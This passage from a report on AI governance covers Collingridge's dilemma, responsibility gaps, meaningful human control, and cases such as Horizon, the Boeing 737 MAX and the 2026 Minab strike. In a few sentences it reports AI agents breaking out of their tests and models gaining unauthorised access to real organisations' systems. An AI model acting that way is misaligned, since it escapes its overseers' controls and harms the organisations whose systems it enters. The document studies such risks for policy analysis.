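Parson judges nuclear power favourably, which matters because Collingridge regarded it as an especially strong example of his dilemma. Parson cites estimates that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island will cause no deaths and that radiation from Chernobyl will eventually cause about 4,000 fatal cancers. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. These figures show that people can operate an entrenched technology more safely than its critics expected. But Collingridge was also concerned that a country could not cheaply reverse its decision after building a fleet of reactors, and the figures do not address that concern.

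Parson is less optimistic about AI. He includes it among technologies so loosely defined that one name covers many activities with different risks. A rule for "AI" might restrict harmless uses, miss dangerous ones, or become easy to evade after a small technical change. The risks also depend heavily on how people use the technology, which is hard to predict. For such cases Parson suggests acting earlier and on weaker evidence, with rules that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn. He would also give technical bodies more authority to decide what the rules cover, and accepts that this raises problems of accountability and democratic legitimacy.

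### Who is doing the steering?

Genus and Stirling would rather involve more of the public. They complain that writers on "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy, constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect accountability and power. In their reading, Collingridge thought technologies become inflexible because officials and large firms promote them through closed dealings, often without the people who will live with the results. He wanted groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto.

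They also describe a kind of accountability that can begin before anyone knows a technology's consequences. People can examine whether its development is open, inclusive, gradual, flexible and reversible. A forum could not fairly blame the hospital for a harm nobody could have foreseen, but it could ask why the hospital signed a ten-year contract with no way out. This links the report's two goals, because a forum can demand early on that an organisation preserve control and later judge how it used that control.

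Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not explain how to identify everyone a technology will affect, or how weaker groups could gain real influence over stronger ones. His preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems such as climate change that may require fast and sweeping action.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) argues that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, about knowledge, and about power and actors. It questions all three in light of changes in how science and innovation work, and notes that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma by proposing ways to keep technology controllable. He meant it as a problem to work on, not as proof that nothing can be done.

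Technology in wide use may be hard to steer because nobody was ever fully in control of it. The French philosopher Alain remarked that fishermen in Brittany copied their boats from other boats, and that bad boats sank before anyone could copy them, so the sea in effect determined which designs survived. Digital technology may develop similarly. Engineers introduce variations using tools from earlier engineers, and users determine which variations spread, then change their habits in response. On this view, laws that constrain only the designers will disappoint, and governments can at best nudge the technology and its users with incentives, penalties and education.

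This usefully corrects the idea that a single person steers a technology, but it does not remove Collingridge's problem. Even a nudge is usually easier to make before a whole society has reorganised itself around the technology.

### Experimenting instead of predicting

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, applies similar ideas to AI systems that continue to learn after their release. Unintended consequences can result from carelessness, from ignorance that reasonable care could not have prevented, or from events and choices that come after a technology is designed. Careful design mainly helps with carelessness. Van de Poel expects the other two causes to affect AI systems more than older technologies, because AI systems can adapt to their surroundings without human intervention.

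He therefore proposes that societies treat the introduction of AI as an experiment and ask whether the experiment is acceptable, instead of approving the technology once and for all. Developers should build in some constraints that the system cannot lose as it changes, including transparency, accountability and reversibility. For instance, a system could store earlier versions of itself so that people can return to one that behaved acceptably.

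Van de Poel also wants designers to let people intervene in ways the designers did not plan, although the same freedom allows misuse. He accepts that a chainsaw should have a lock that forces the user to hold it with both hands, since the gain in safety outweighs the lost freedom.

He claims only that people should be able to reverse changes to an AI system, not that they can reverse everything the system has caused. The difference matters once a technology is entrenched. Restoring last year's ranking software might take minutes, but it would not bring back the nurses the hospital no longer employs. An experiment remains reversible in practice only if the people running it also limit what comes to depend on it.

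### Does AI fit the dilemma in 2026?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, describes AI's recent history in a way that closely resembles the dilemma. He argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, whereas current models provide rich evidence of what can go wrong. If he is right, slowing down would have been easiest when researchers would have learned the least from it.

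After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of their tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Amodei acknowledges that the OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but fears that a more capable group of agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. The evidence is partial, because people have observed the behaviour but not damage on that scale.

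Companies have continued to commit large sums. In the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic made agreements to buy computing power that may total as much as $517 billion, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Much of that sum is committed for years ahead.

Data centres have several of Collingridge's warning signs, including high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. But spending is an imperfect measure of entrenchment because it does not commit anyone to a particular design. The same data centre can run a cautious model or a reckless one. Companies still have to earn enough to pay for the data centres, though, which makes any slowdown more expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe this capital as a bet on speed and point out that nobody can take back the part already built.

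Individual AI systems can still be fairly easy to correct. A developer that runs a model on its own computers and keeps earlier versions can go back to one of them. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot recall them. Changing the direction of the whole field is much harder, because of competition as well as money. Collingridge thought competition makes technologies harder to redirect because rivals concentrate on doing the same thing better and stop considering alternatives.

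### What the laboratory leaders said about slowing down

The leaders' statements in September 2026 varied more than Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary that none of them could slow down alone. Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" of improvement and proposed three steps. Anthropic committed on its own to the first, which gives outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The second step, which includes common limits on the rate of progress, requires coordination across the industry, and the third requires coordination between governments.

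*Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports how other leaders responded. Sam Altman of OpenAI said progress should be slower than it could be, but would still be rapid. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction of Amodei's plan correct, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, saying every laboratory already has the incentive and ability to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI developers use, also opposed a coordinated slowdown and said market forces were enough.

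In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. A laboratory can still slow its own work if it accepts the losses. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public, and the losses would be especially large for a company in that position.

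Governments could change those incentives, but they may act too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that within four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Political institutions move much more slowly. Control can therefore come too late because the technology changes faster, even if it is no more entrenched than the car was at the same age. One proposal is for laboratories to publish how long they take to build their systems and how long to check them.

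AI fits the dilemma, but the dilemma's two halves overlap. The knowledge that might have guided the early, easy choices about the car came decades after them, whereas warnings about AI are arriving while companies are still building much of what will make it hard to change. This leaves some opportunity to apply Collingridge's remedies, especially keeping options open. In 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments together slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work (Quartz, 2026). The employees who signed the July statement said the world still lacked the technical and political tools to do this.

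Having the option would not oblige anyone to use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. Such limits would have drawbacks even if the feared harms never came, and Altman has said that safety measures of this kind have "significant costs" but that pacing is worth them. Croy's question of how much to give up for flexibility remains open, because nobody yet knows how likely or how large those harms are.

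## Can people be responsible for what a system does on its own?

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible when an AI system causes harm by doing something that nobody chose or expected. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the example of an office tower whose lifts learn from the building's traffic. One lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and missing his meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the wait. Matthias expected such cases to become common, because learning machines are too useful to give up.

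### The argument for a gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human instructions. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. The people who make and use a learning system lack that control and foresight for some of what it does.
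3. The system cannot be responsible itself.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such systems cause.

Premise 1 fits the way people usually assign responsibility for products. If a man burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect it. Sometimes neither party has control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

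Matthias supports premise 2 by describing how programmers have gradually given up control. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction. A neural network instead stores what it learns in a large set of numbers, and its makers have to infer what it has learned by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, so errors are part of the method. If the system goes on learning after its release, its makers must allow some of those errors to happen in use. An autonomous agent may also act where its maker cannot see it, and the maker may not hear of a fault until much later.

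Sparrow defends premise 3 by connecting responsibility with punishment. A robot could be responsible for a war crime only if it could deserve punishment, and punishment has to make the offender suffer. A robot whose suffering mattered to us in that way would be a moral person. Sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using robots, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives. Sparrow doubts such machines will ever exist. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why that person acted. He concludes that it would be wrong to use weapons that leave nobody responsible.

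A few philosophers reject premise 3. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) defends the view in its title, and Christian List has suggested that some AI systems could bear responsibility as companies do. Even if they are right, blaming the lift would help the executive little, because the lift has no money to pay him and the manufacturer could still be to blame as well.

### Is it enough that a system is unpredictable?

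Premise 2 is easier to doubt. The manufacturer could not predict that this executive would miss this meeting, but it could predict that its lifts would sometimes keep people waiting. Matthias rejects this reply because knowing how most lifts perform does not guarantee against a particular error. Yet people are often responsible for taking a known risk. An artillery officer cannot predict exactly where each shell will land, but is still responsible for the ones that miss. Even Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if its manual did not warn of the danger.

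Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for weapons that are merely unpredictable. His argument is about more strongly autonomous weapons, which form and revise their own goals and act on them. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions their commander does not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Unpredictability is not the main problem, since a commander might find a child assassin more reliable than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow thinks advanced weapons could also make decisions that their commanders do not control and for which the weapons are not fully responsible.

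The comparison also suggests an answer to him. If a commander sends children into battle, many people would blame the commander for the deaths that follow, partly because the children can't be fully responsible. The commander didn't control each decision but did choose to let children make them.

### Guidance control

Whether an earlier choice of this kind is enough depends on what sort of control responsibility requires. Matthias and some of his critics take their idea of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who believe that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes like any other event. In their 1998 theory, a person is responsible for an action only if they had "guidance control" over it, which has two conditions.

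The first condition is that the process behind the person's decision responds to reasons. It must lead the person to recognise good reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in at least some. Suppose a man with a severe fear of open spaces sees someone collapse in the street. He knows he ought to help, but his fear keeps him indoors however strong the reason to go out, so he does not meet this condition.

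The second condition is that the process is the person's own. They must understand that their choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame them for it. A brainwashed person does not meet this condition, but someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin does, because they know the result will be random and choose to rely on it. They cannot blame the coin, even though nobody could have predicted how it would land.

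### From weapons to a general theory

The phrase "meaningful human control" began in the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that humans should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Governments and scholars liked the principle but had no detailed theory of what it meant. Some writers insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Another thought it was enough for commanders to follow NATO's targeting procedures before releasing the weapon.

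In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extend guidance control from one person's mind to a whole system of people and machines. Their theory has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, which correspond roughly to the two conditions of guidance control.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts in its environment. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that someone knows a fact only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Good results do not show that a system is tracking the right thing. One image classifier appeared to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was detecting snow in the background and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

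The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that people may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a pilot who has to rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency may be responsible for a crash if they could have checked the system beforehand and did not. If the designers made such a check impossible, they may be responsible.

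Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore agree that nobody has to approve each attack, but they doubt that following NATO's procedures is enough, because a general with an official duty to assess a weapon may not be able to do so. The general would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether it can obey the laws of war in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off immediately.

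A system can also do terrible things while under meaningful human control. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the weapon is doing what the commander wants, and the commander is guilty.

### One crash and two conditions

In 2016 a driver died in a car in autonomous mode because the system mistook a large white truck ahead for part of the sky. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention this crash but do not analyse it. Their two conditions raise different questions about it.

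Tracking depends on whether the car would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. The driver wanted to arrive alive, which was a reason to brake for a truck and to carry on under an empty sky. The car carried on in both cases, so it was not tracking whether a truck was there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not expect perfect reliability, and say that designers may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. Remedies include better cameras and changes to the surroundings, such as separate lanes that keep autonomous cars away from traffic they cannot handle.

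Tracing depends on what the people involved understood. The table gives three invented versions of the crash.

| What happened before the crash | Who understood the car's limits | Who knew they would have to answer | Is tracing met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers knew of the fault but left safety to the driver, who knew it was his job but overrated the car | The engineers | The driver | No |
| The driver had learned of the fault in training, knew it was his job to watch the road and watched a film | The driver | The driver | Yes |
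| The chief engineer knew of the fault, knew she would have to answer for it and released the car | The chief engineer | The chief engineer | Yes |

In the first version both kinds of understanding exist, but no single person has both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern with programmers and military commanders, and call it a responsibility gap. They require that people can do their part in practice as well as on paper, so the driver was not "in a position" to understand the fault just because page 212 of the manual described it. For the same reason, they recommend better training and licensing.

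Suppose the car had asked a remote operator for permission to continue. The operator sees only a light, and presses a button whenever it comes on. He is "in the loop", and the crash would not have happened without him. But he would have pressed the button whether the object was a truck or the sky, so the car's behaviour does not depend on any reason he has for stopping or continuing. He also cannot find out what the system is likely to get wrong. He therefore fails both conditions. He may still get the blame, but whoever designed his job is a better candidate for it.

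### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system should track human reasons, but they do not specify whose. They suggest that a car should always obey society's traffic rules, and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not a driver's personal interpretation of them. Later work with Giulio Mecacci arranged reasons on a scale from near to distant. For example, a car may turn right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, because he wants to get home, or because he wants to be well rested for work the next day.

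In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that the reasons a system is supposed to track are intentions and plans, and that people can be wrong about what they have reason to do. He distinguishes motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. If the driver in 2016, like the car, mistook the truck for sky, he had a motivating reason to carry on and a normative reason to stop. A car that tracked his beliefs would still have hit the truck. Veluwenkamp concludes that systems should track normative reasons. He adds that Fischer and Ravizza must have meant normative reasons too, since even a drug addict with no control over the habit acts on beliefs and desires.

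This makes it harder to say who is responsible. According to some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reasons. If so, a truck in the way gives the designer and the driver the same reason for the car to stop, so knowing which reasons the car tracks does not show which of them was in control. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking to judge how the system should behave, and tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

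That makes tracing very important. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to lead to someone who can prevent harm, but their definition of the condition mentions only understanding. Suppose the chief engineer in the third version had wanted to delay the car but her managers had overruled her. She would still have had the required understanding, but no power to act on it.

### Four properties for designers

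In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) address this problem among others. They turn the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards, and illustrate them with self-driving cars and with software that scores job applicants' video interviews.

The first is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers specify the road and weather conditions in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that designers also specify what the system should and should not do, after consulting the people it affects. For interview software, this could include reducing discrimination and letting applicants decide how to present themselves.

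The second is that people and AI systems have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. If a driver believes the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, nobody is watching the road.

The third property is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. This would protect the overruled engineer. A manager may have the final say over whom to hire, but has little ability to use it if the software's scores come without explanation and the manager merely signs them off. A driver whose car raises the alarm at the last second has authority over the car but little ability to control it in the time left.

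The fourth is a two-way link between human decisions and what the system does. People who make morally important decisions should know at the time that they are responsible for them. Investigators should be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions behind it, which requires a record of those decisions. Such a record would identify the managers who overruled the engineer.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues arrived at these properties by brainstorming across several disciplines, and did not test them on working systems. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, still finds too little explicit guidance on how to apply the concept. Research on automated driving has progressed significantly, and includes a method for scoring how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. Extensive discussions about weapons have produced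 no clear way to apply it. Surgical robots usually copy the movements of a surgeon's hands, so the difficult cases have rarely arisen in surgery.

### Does the gap come from the technology?

Researchers working on meaningful human control accept that premise 2 is sometimes true and try to make it false through better design. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, agrees that this is possible and concludes that any responsibility gap will come from human choices, not from the technology's complexity. She criticises Matthias and Sparrow for writing as if a technology's development were inevitable and engineers simply followed it. Funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence which machines people build and use.

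Johnson separates the choice to release a machine that nobody understands or controls from the choice to accept that nobody is responsible for it. Making the first choice does not commit people to the second. In 2014 she could treat both as questions about the future. Developers have since largely made the first choice by releasing AI agents whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, but the second remains open.

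She also doubts premise 1 as a general rule. The law sometimes makes people liable for harm they could not control, and engineers have a professional duty to answer for dangerous products. Using Bovens's definition, she argues that accountability depends on who owes an explanation to whom, and that people settle this through shared expectations. After a crash, a forum can ask the designer whether the design was adequate, the manufacturer whether the parts met the specification and the driver whether he followed the instructions. Johnson also sees a practical reason to keep humans accountable, because doing so pushes developers to make their machines safe.

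In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum distinguished answering for a harm from being to blame for it, and her distinction supports Johnson here. Suppose a dog breaks a lead that was in good condition and bites a child. The owner may have done nothing wrong, but still owes the parents an explanation and probably an offer to pay the doctor. On this view, premise 1 is true of blame and false of accountability. The lift manufacturer could be blameless and still have to explain to the executive why he waited for half an hour.

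### Is there a gap at all?

Tigard (2020) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* and denies that the technology creates a gap. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*: either responsibility leads back to a person, so there is no gap, or it leads to nobody, so the demand to hold someone responsible was mistaken and nothing is missing. Tigard could therefore accept all three premises in a particular case and still deny that their conclusion describes a gap. He also challenges premise 3 by suggesting that it may be appropriate to attribute some kinds of responsibility to some machines.

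The second possibility is plausible for blame. Nobody thinks morality has a gap because no one is to blame for the vehicle lost on Mars. It is less convincing for explanations, which the relatives of someone killed by a weapon can reasonably demand whether or not anyone is at fault. Tigard takes such demands seriously in another paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), which treats asking for answers as one way people locate responsibility.

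*Find the Gap* (2024) supports part of Tigard's case. It points out that people routinely have gaps in knowledge and control and still hold one another responsible, so these gaps cannot be what makes AI special. But it criticizes Tigard for not explaining what justifies such flexible practices. It argues that they are justified because they help make people more responsible. For example, a manufacturer that has to explain why its lift stranded an executive is likely to take more care with the next lift.

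### Could a gap be a good thing?

Danaher accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps but denies that they are always bad. He focuses on tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, some doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. Even if a doctor chose as well as anyone could, she might still feel that she had wronged the patient who went without.

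According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices, which have no good answer, in three ways. They can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, which means ignoring the truth. They can accept responsibility for it, which may bring guilt and harsh blame. Or they can delegate it, which moves the burden to somebody else. Facebook, for example, employs thousands of people to review disturbing posts so that its users don't have to see them, and the work can be traumatic. Danaher argues that delegating to a machine can avoid some of these problems, but only if people accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the choice.

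Danaher claims this only for some cases. If two patients have an equal claim to the last bed, it may be a mercy to let software choose between them. But the man with the heart condition waited four hours because the software had wrongly assessed how ill he was, not because of a tragic choice, and that error needs an explanation and a correction. Even for the last bed, someone decided to use the software and approved the rule it follows. Danaher's argument may spare the doctor on duty, but it gives the hospital no reason to stop checking whether the rule is fair.

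### What survives

A European Commission report on autonomous vehicles, which Danaher summarises, divides the problem into five possible gaps. There may be nobody to answer publicly for a harm, nobody to blame, nobody to pay compensation, nobody with a duty to prevent harm, or nobody who tries to become the kind of person who takes responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem similarly, into four gaps.

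Institutions can address most of these gaps. A legislature can decide who pays, a regulator can decide who must explain, and a company can give named people the duty to look for faults and the training to take it seriously. But no institution can make someone blameworthy by decree, so a gap in blame remains. If everyone involved took reasonable care and the harm can't fairly be traced to anyone's earlier choice, Matthias and Sparrow's argument succeeds, and punishing anyone involved would be unjust.

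As people learn more, developers can probably excuse fewer harms as unforeseeable. Collingridge's point about early ignorance applies here, because a developer can reasonably say that it did not foresee a harm only while that kind of harm is new. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests in 2026, other developers could no longer call such behaviour unforeseeable. They might still be unable to predict exactly what an agent would do on a given day, but an artillery officer is responsible for a bombardment without being able to predict where each shell will land.

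Another problem may remain even when someone is clearly accountable. *Owning Decisions* (2024) distinguishes accountability from attributability, which concerns whether an action expresses something about the person who performed it. A hospital can require a doctor to answer for every ranking of patients its software produces, and she may do so conscientiously. But if she has no view of her own about who should be treated first, the ranking does not express her judgement, and she has no reasons of her own to give a patient who asks why she put him last.

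## What goes wrong when those who answer are not those in control?

Making someone answer for a system does little to prevent harm if that person can't change what the system does. Giving control to people who never have to answer for the system is also risky, because they have less reason to take care. Grote and colleagues build a theory on these two points, in which the risk from AI rises when the people who control a system are not the people accountable for it. In their theory, control requires influence, transparency and predictability together.

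### Six propositions

The theory consists of six propositions:

1. The better control and accountability match during the development and use of AI, the more developers and users can reduce its risks.
2. A match is more likely if people consider early on how far a system adapts by itself, and how that affects each party's control and accountability.
3. A match is more likely if the parties govern the system jointly than if one company's managers set the rules.
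4. A match is more likely if the parties negotiate for joint gains instead of treating every gain as someone else's loss.
5. Parties are more likely to negotiate in this way if they share information extensively and try to see the problem from each other's position.
6. They are also more likely to do so, even when some are much more powerful than others, if all of them accept accountability as a shared norm.

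Grote and colleagues use the second proposition to work out who should answer for what. Suppose the ranking software follows a few simple rules that a nurse can understand, and leaves the final order to her. The nurse should then answer for the ranking, and the developer for giving her software that works and that she can control. The hospital must give her time to use her own judgement and must not punish her for overruling the software.

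If the software is too complex for the nurse to understand but has stopped learning, the developer should answer for the results, because the developer can limit how hospitals use it. If the software keeps learning from new patients, even the developer has only partial control, so it has to test and monitor the software and restrict it to suitable conditions, much as a face recognition system might accept only well-lit photographs. If the developer's staff still cannot control the software, the developer's senior managers should answer for it.

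Without that last step, a company could escape accountability by building something nobody controls. The company's managers can fairly answer for such a system because they controlled the decision to build and release it.

Grote and colleagues leave the testing of this theory to future research. The evidence they cite for the first proposition is indirect and comes from studies of people at work, not of AI. Accountability causes people less stress when they have more autonomy in their jobs, and it reduces biases in their decisions only if they understand those biases. Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows that matching control with accountability makes AI systems safer. A direct test might compare hospitals that use the same software but give their nurses different powers to overrule it.

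### Four combinations

The table gives a real case of each combination of control and accountability.

| | Had to answer for the result | Did not have to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Had control** | Teams in an Amazon challenge had to build a chatbot that held engaging conversations. Most relied on scripted rules instead of a large language model, so that they could keep what it said within acceptable limits. | Boeing designed the 737 MAX, and its own employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf. Two crashes killed 346 people. |
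| **Lacked control** | British sub-postmasters had to make up shortfalls reported by an accounting system they could not inspect. Courts convicted more than 900 people. | Two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until a biology book cost more than $23 million. |

Grote and colleagues use the chatbot teams to show how accountability can lead people to keep control. In the 2011 booksellers' case, the biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at 1.270589 times the first one's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. Either seller could have changed its own rule, but neither controlled the combined effect, which did no harm because nobody had to buy the book.

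The sub-postmasters suffered far more. They are self-employed and run local branches for the Post Office, a company owned by the British state. From 1999 the Post Office required them to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed a branch held too little money, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to pay the difference. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000. She followed the instructions, and the shortfall doubled.

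In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The sub-postmasters therefore lacked all three parts of control. Yet English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. The Post Office also brought most of the prosecutions itself. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

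This kind of accountability also made the accounts less accurate. A branch could not begin a new accounting period until the sub-postmaster declared that its cash matched Horizon's figures. Some who could not cover a shortfall falsely declared a match, and prosecutors then charged them with false accounting. Hamilton pleaded guilty to that charge after the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. Honest reports of unexplained shortfalls might have exposed Horizon's faults years earlier, but sub-postmasters had good reason to fear reporting them.

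### Boeing and its regulator

Boeing had extensive control over the 737 MAX. The plane's new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from that sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 189 and 157 people respectively.

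The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was responsible for certifying the plane, but the law allowed it to delegate much of the work to Boeing employees, who acted for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. A 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives describes an internal survey in which 39% of these employees said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down the new software, MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who decided what pilots should learn did not know how powerful Boeing had made it.

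Boeing eventually had to answer for the plane. The FAA grounded it for 20 months, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. Boeing had faced the possibility of lawsuits all along, but while it could still have changed the design cheaply, much of the job of questioning the design fell to people whose careers depended on the company.

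### When the nearest person takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had little control over it, often its operator, as happened to the sub-postmasters. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this effect after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

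One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the controls had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators concluded that the valve was shut and cut back the emergency water supply. They took much of the blame for a mistake that the panel had made likely.

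An experiment on attitudes to self-driving cars partly supports Elish. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) described imaginary crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less. People can therefore recognise a machine's fault when only the machine errs, but a human error may distract them from it.

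The nearest person may still deserve some blame, especially if they ignored a danger they could have dealt with. Elish's concept is most useful when investigators have found an operator's error and are about to stop looking. The investigators can go on to ask what the operator could see, how much time they had, and who had arranged the work that way.

### When everyone contributes

A decision can also have so many contributors that none of them seems answerable for it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. It differs from a responsibility gap because several people may each have done something wrong, but it is hard to work out who did what and how much each contribution mattered.

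Many AI systems involve several companies as well as many people. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that the outcome often depends on how these companies' products and services work together. A clinic might rent a chatbot from a start-up, which rents its language model from a large developer, which runs the model on another company's computers. If the developer updates the model, the chatbot may give patients different advice, although nobody at the clinic or the start-up has changed anything.

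Cobbe and colleagues also describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company cannot see who else is in the chain or what they do. The clinic knows the start-up but may never have heard of the firm that supplied the training data, and that firm may not know that its work affects patients. Each can truthfully say that it knew too little to foresee the harm. The companies may also operate in different countries, so no single regulator can question all of them.

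### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a military platform that uses Palantir's software. Maven included Anthropic's AI model Claude, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, according to The Decoder.

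Journalists have identified several failures that may have led to the strike. The US military had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen and the relevant systems did not share information. Other sources told CNN that the platform for preparing targets carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Shrivastav, in *Minab School Strike*, lists further causes from a Bloomberg investigation, including a rushed targeting process and drastic cuts to the teams that protect civilians.

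The US government has said little officially about its part. President Trump said in March he was "willing to live with" whatever the military's report showed, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, declined to comment during the investigation, according to PolitiFact. Airwars notes that by June the government had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby military base but had not admitted causing civilian harm.

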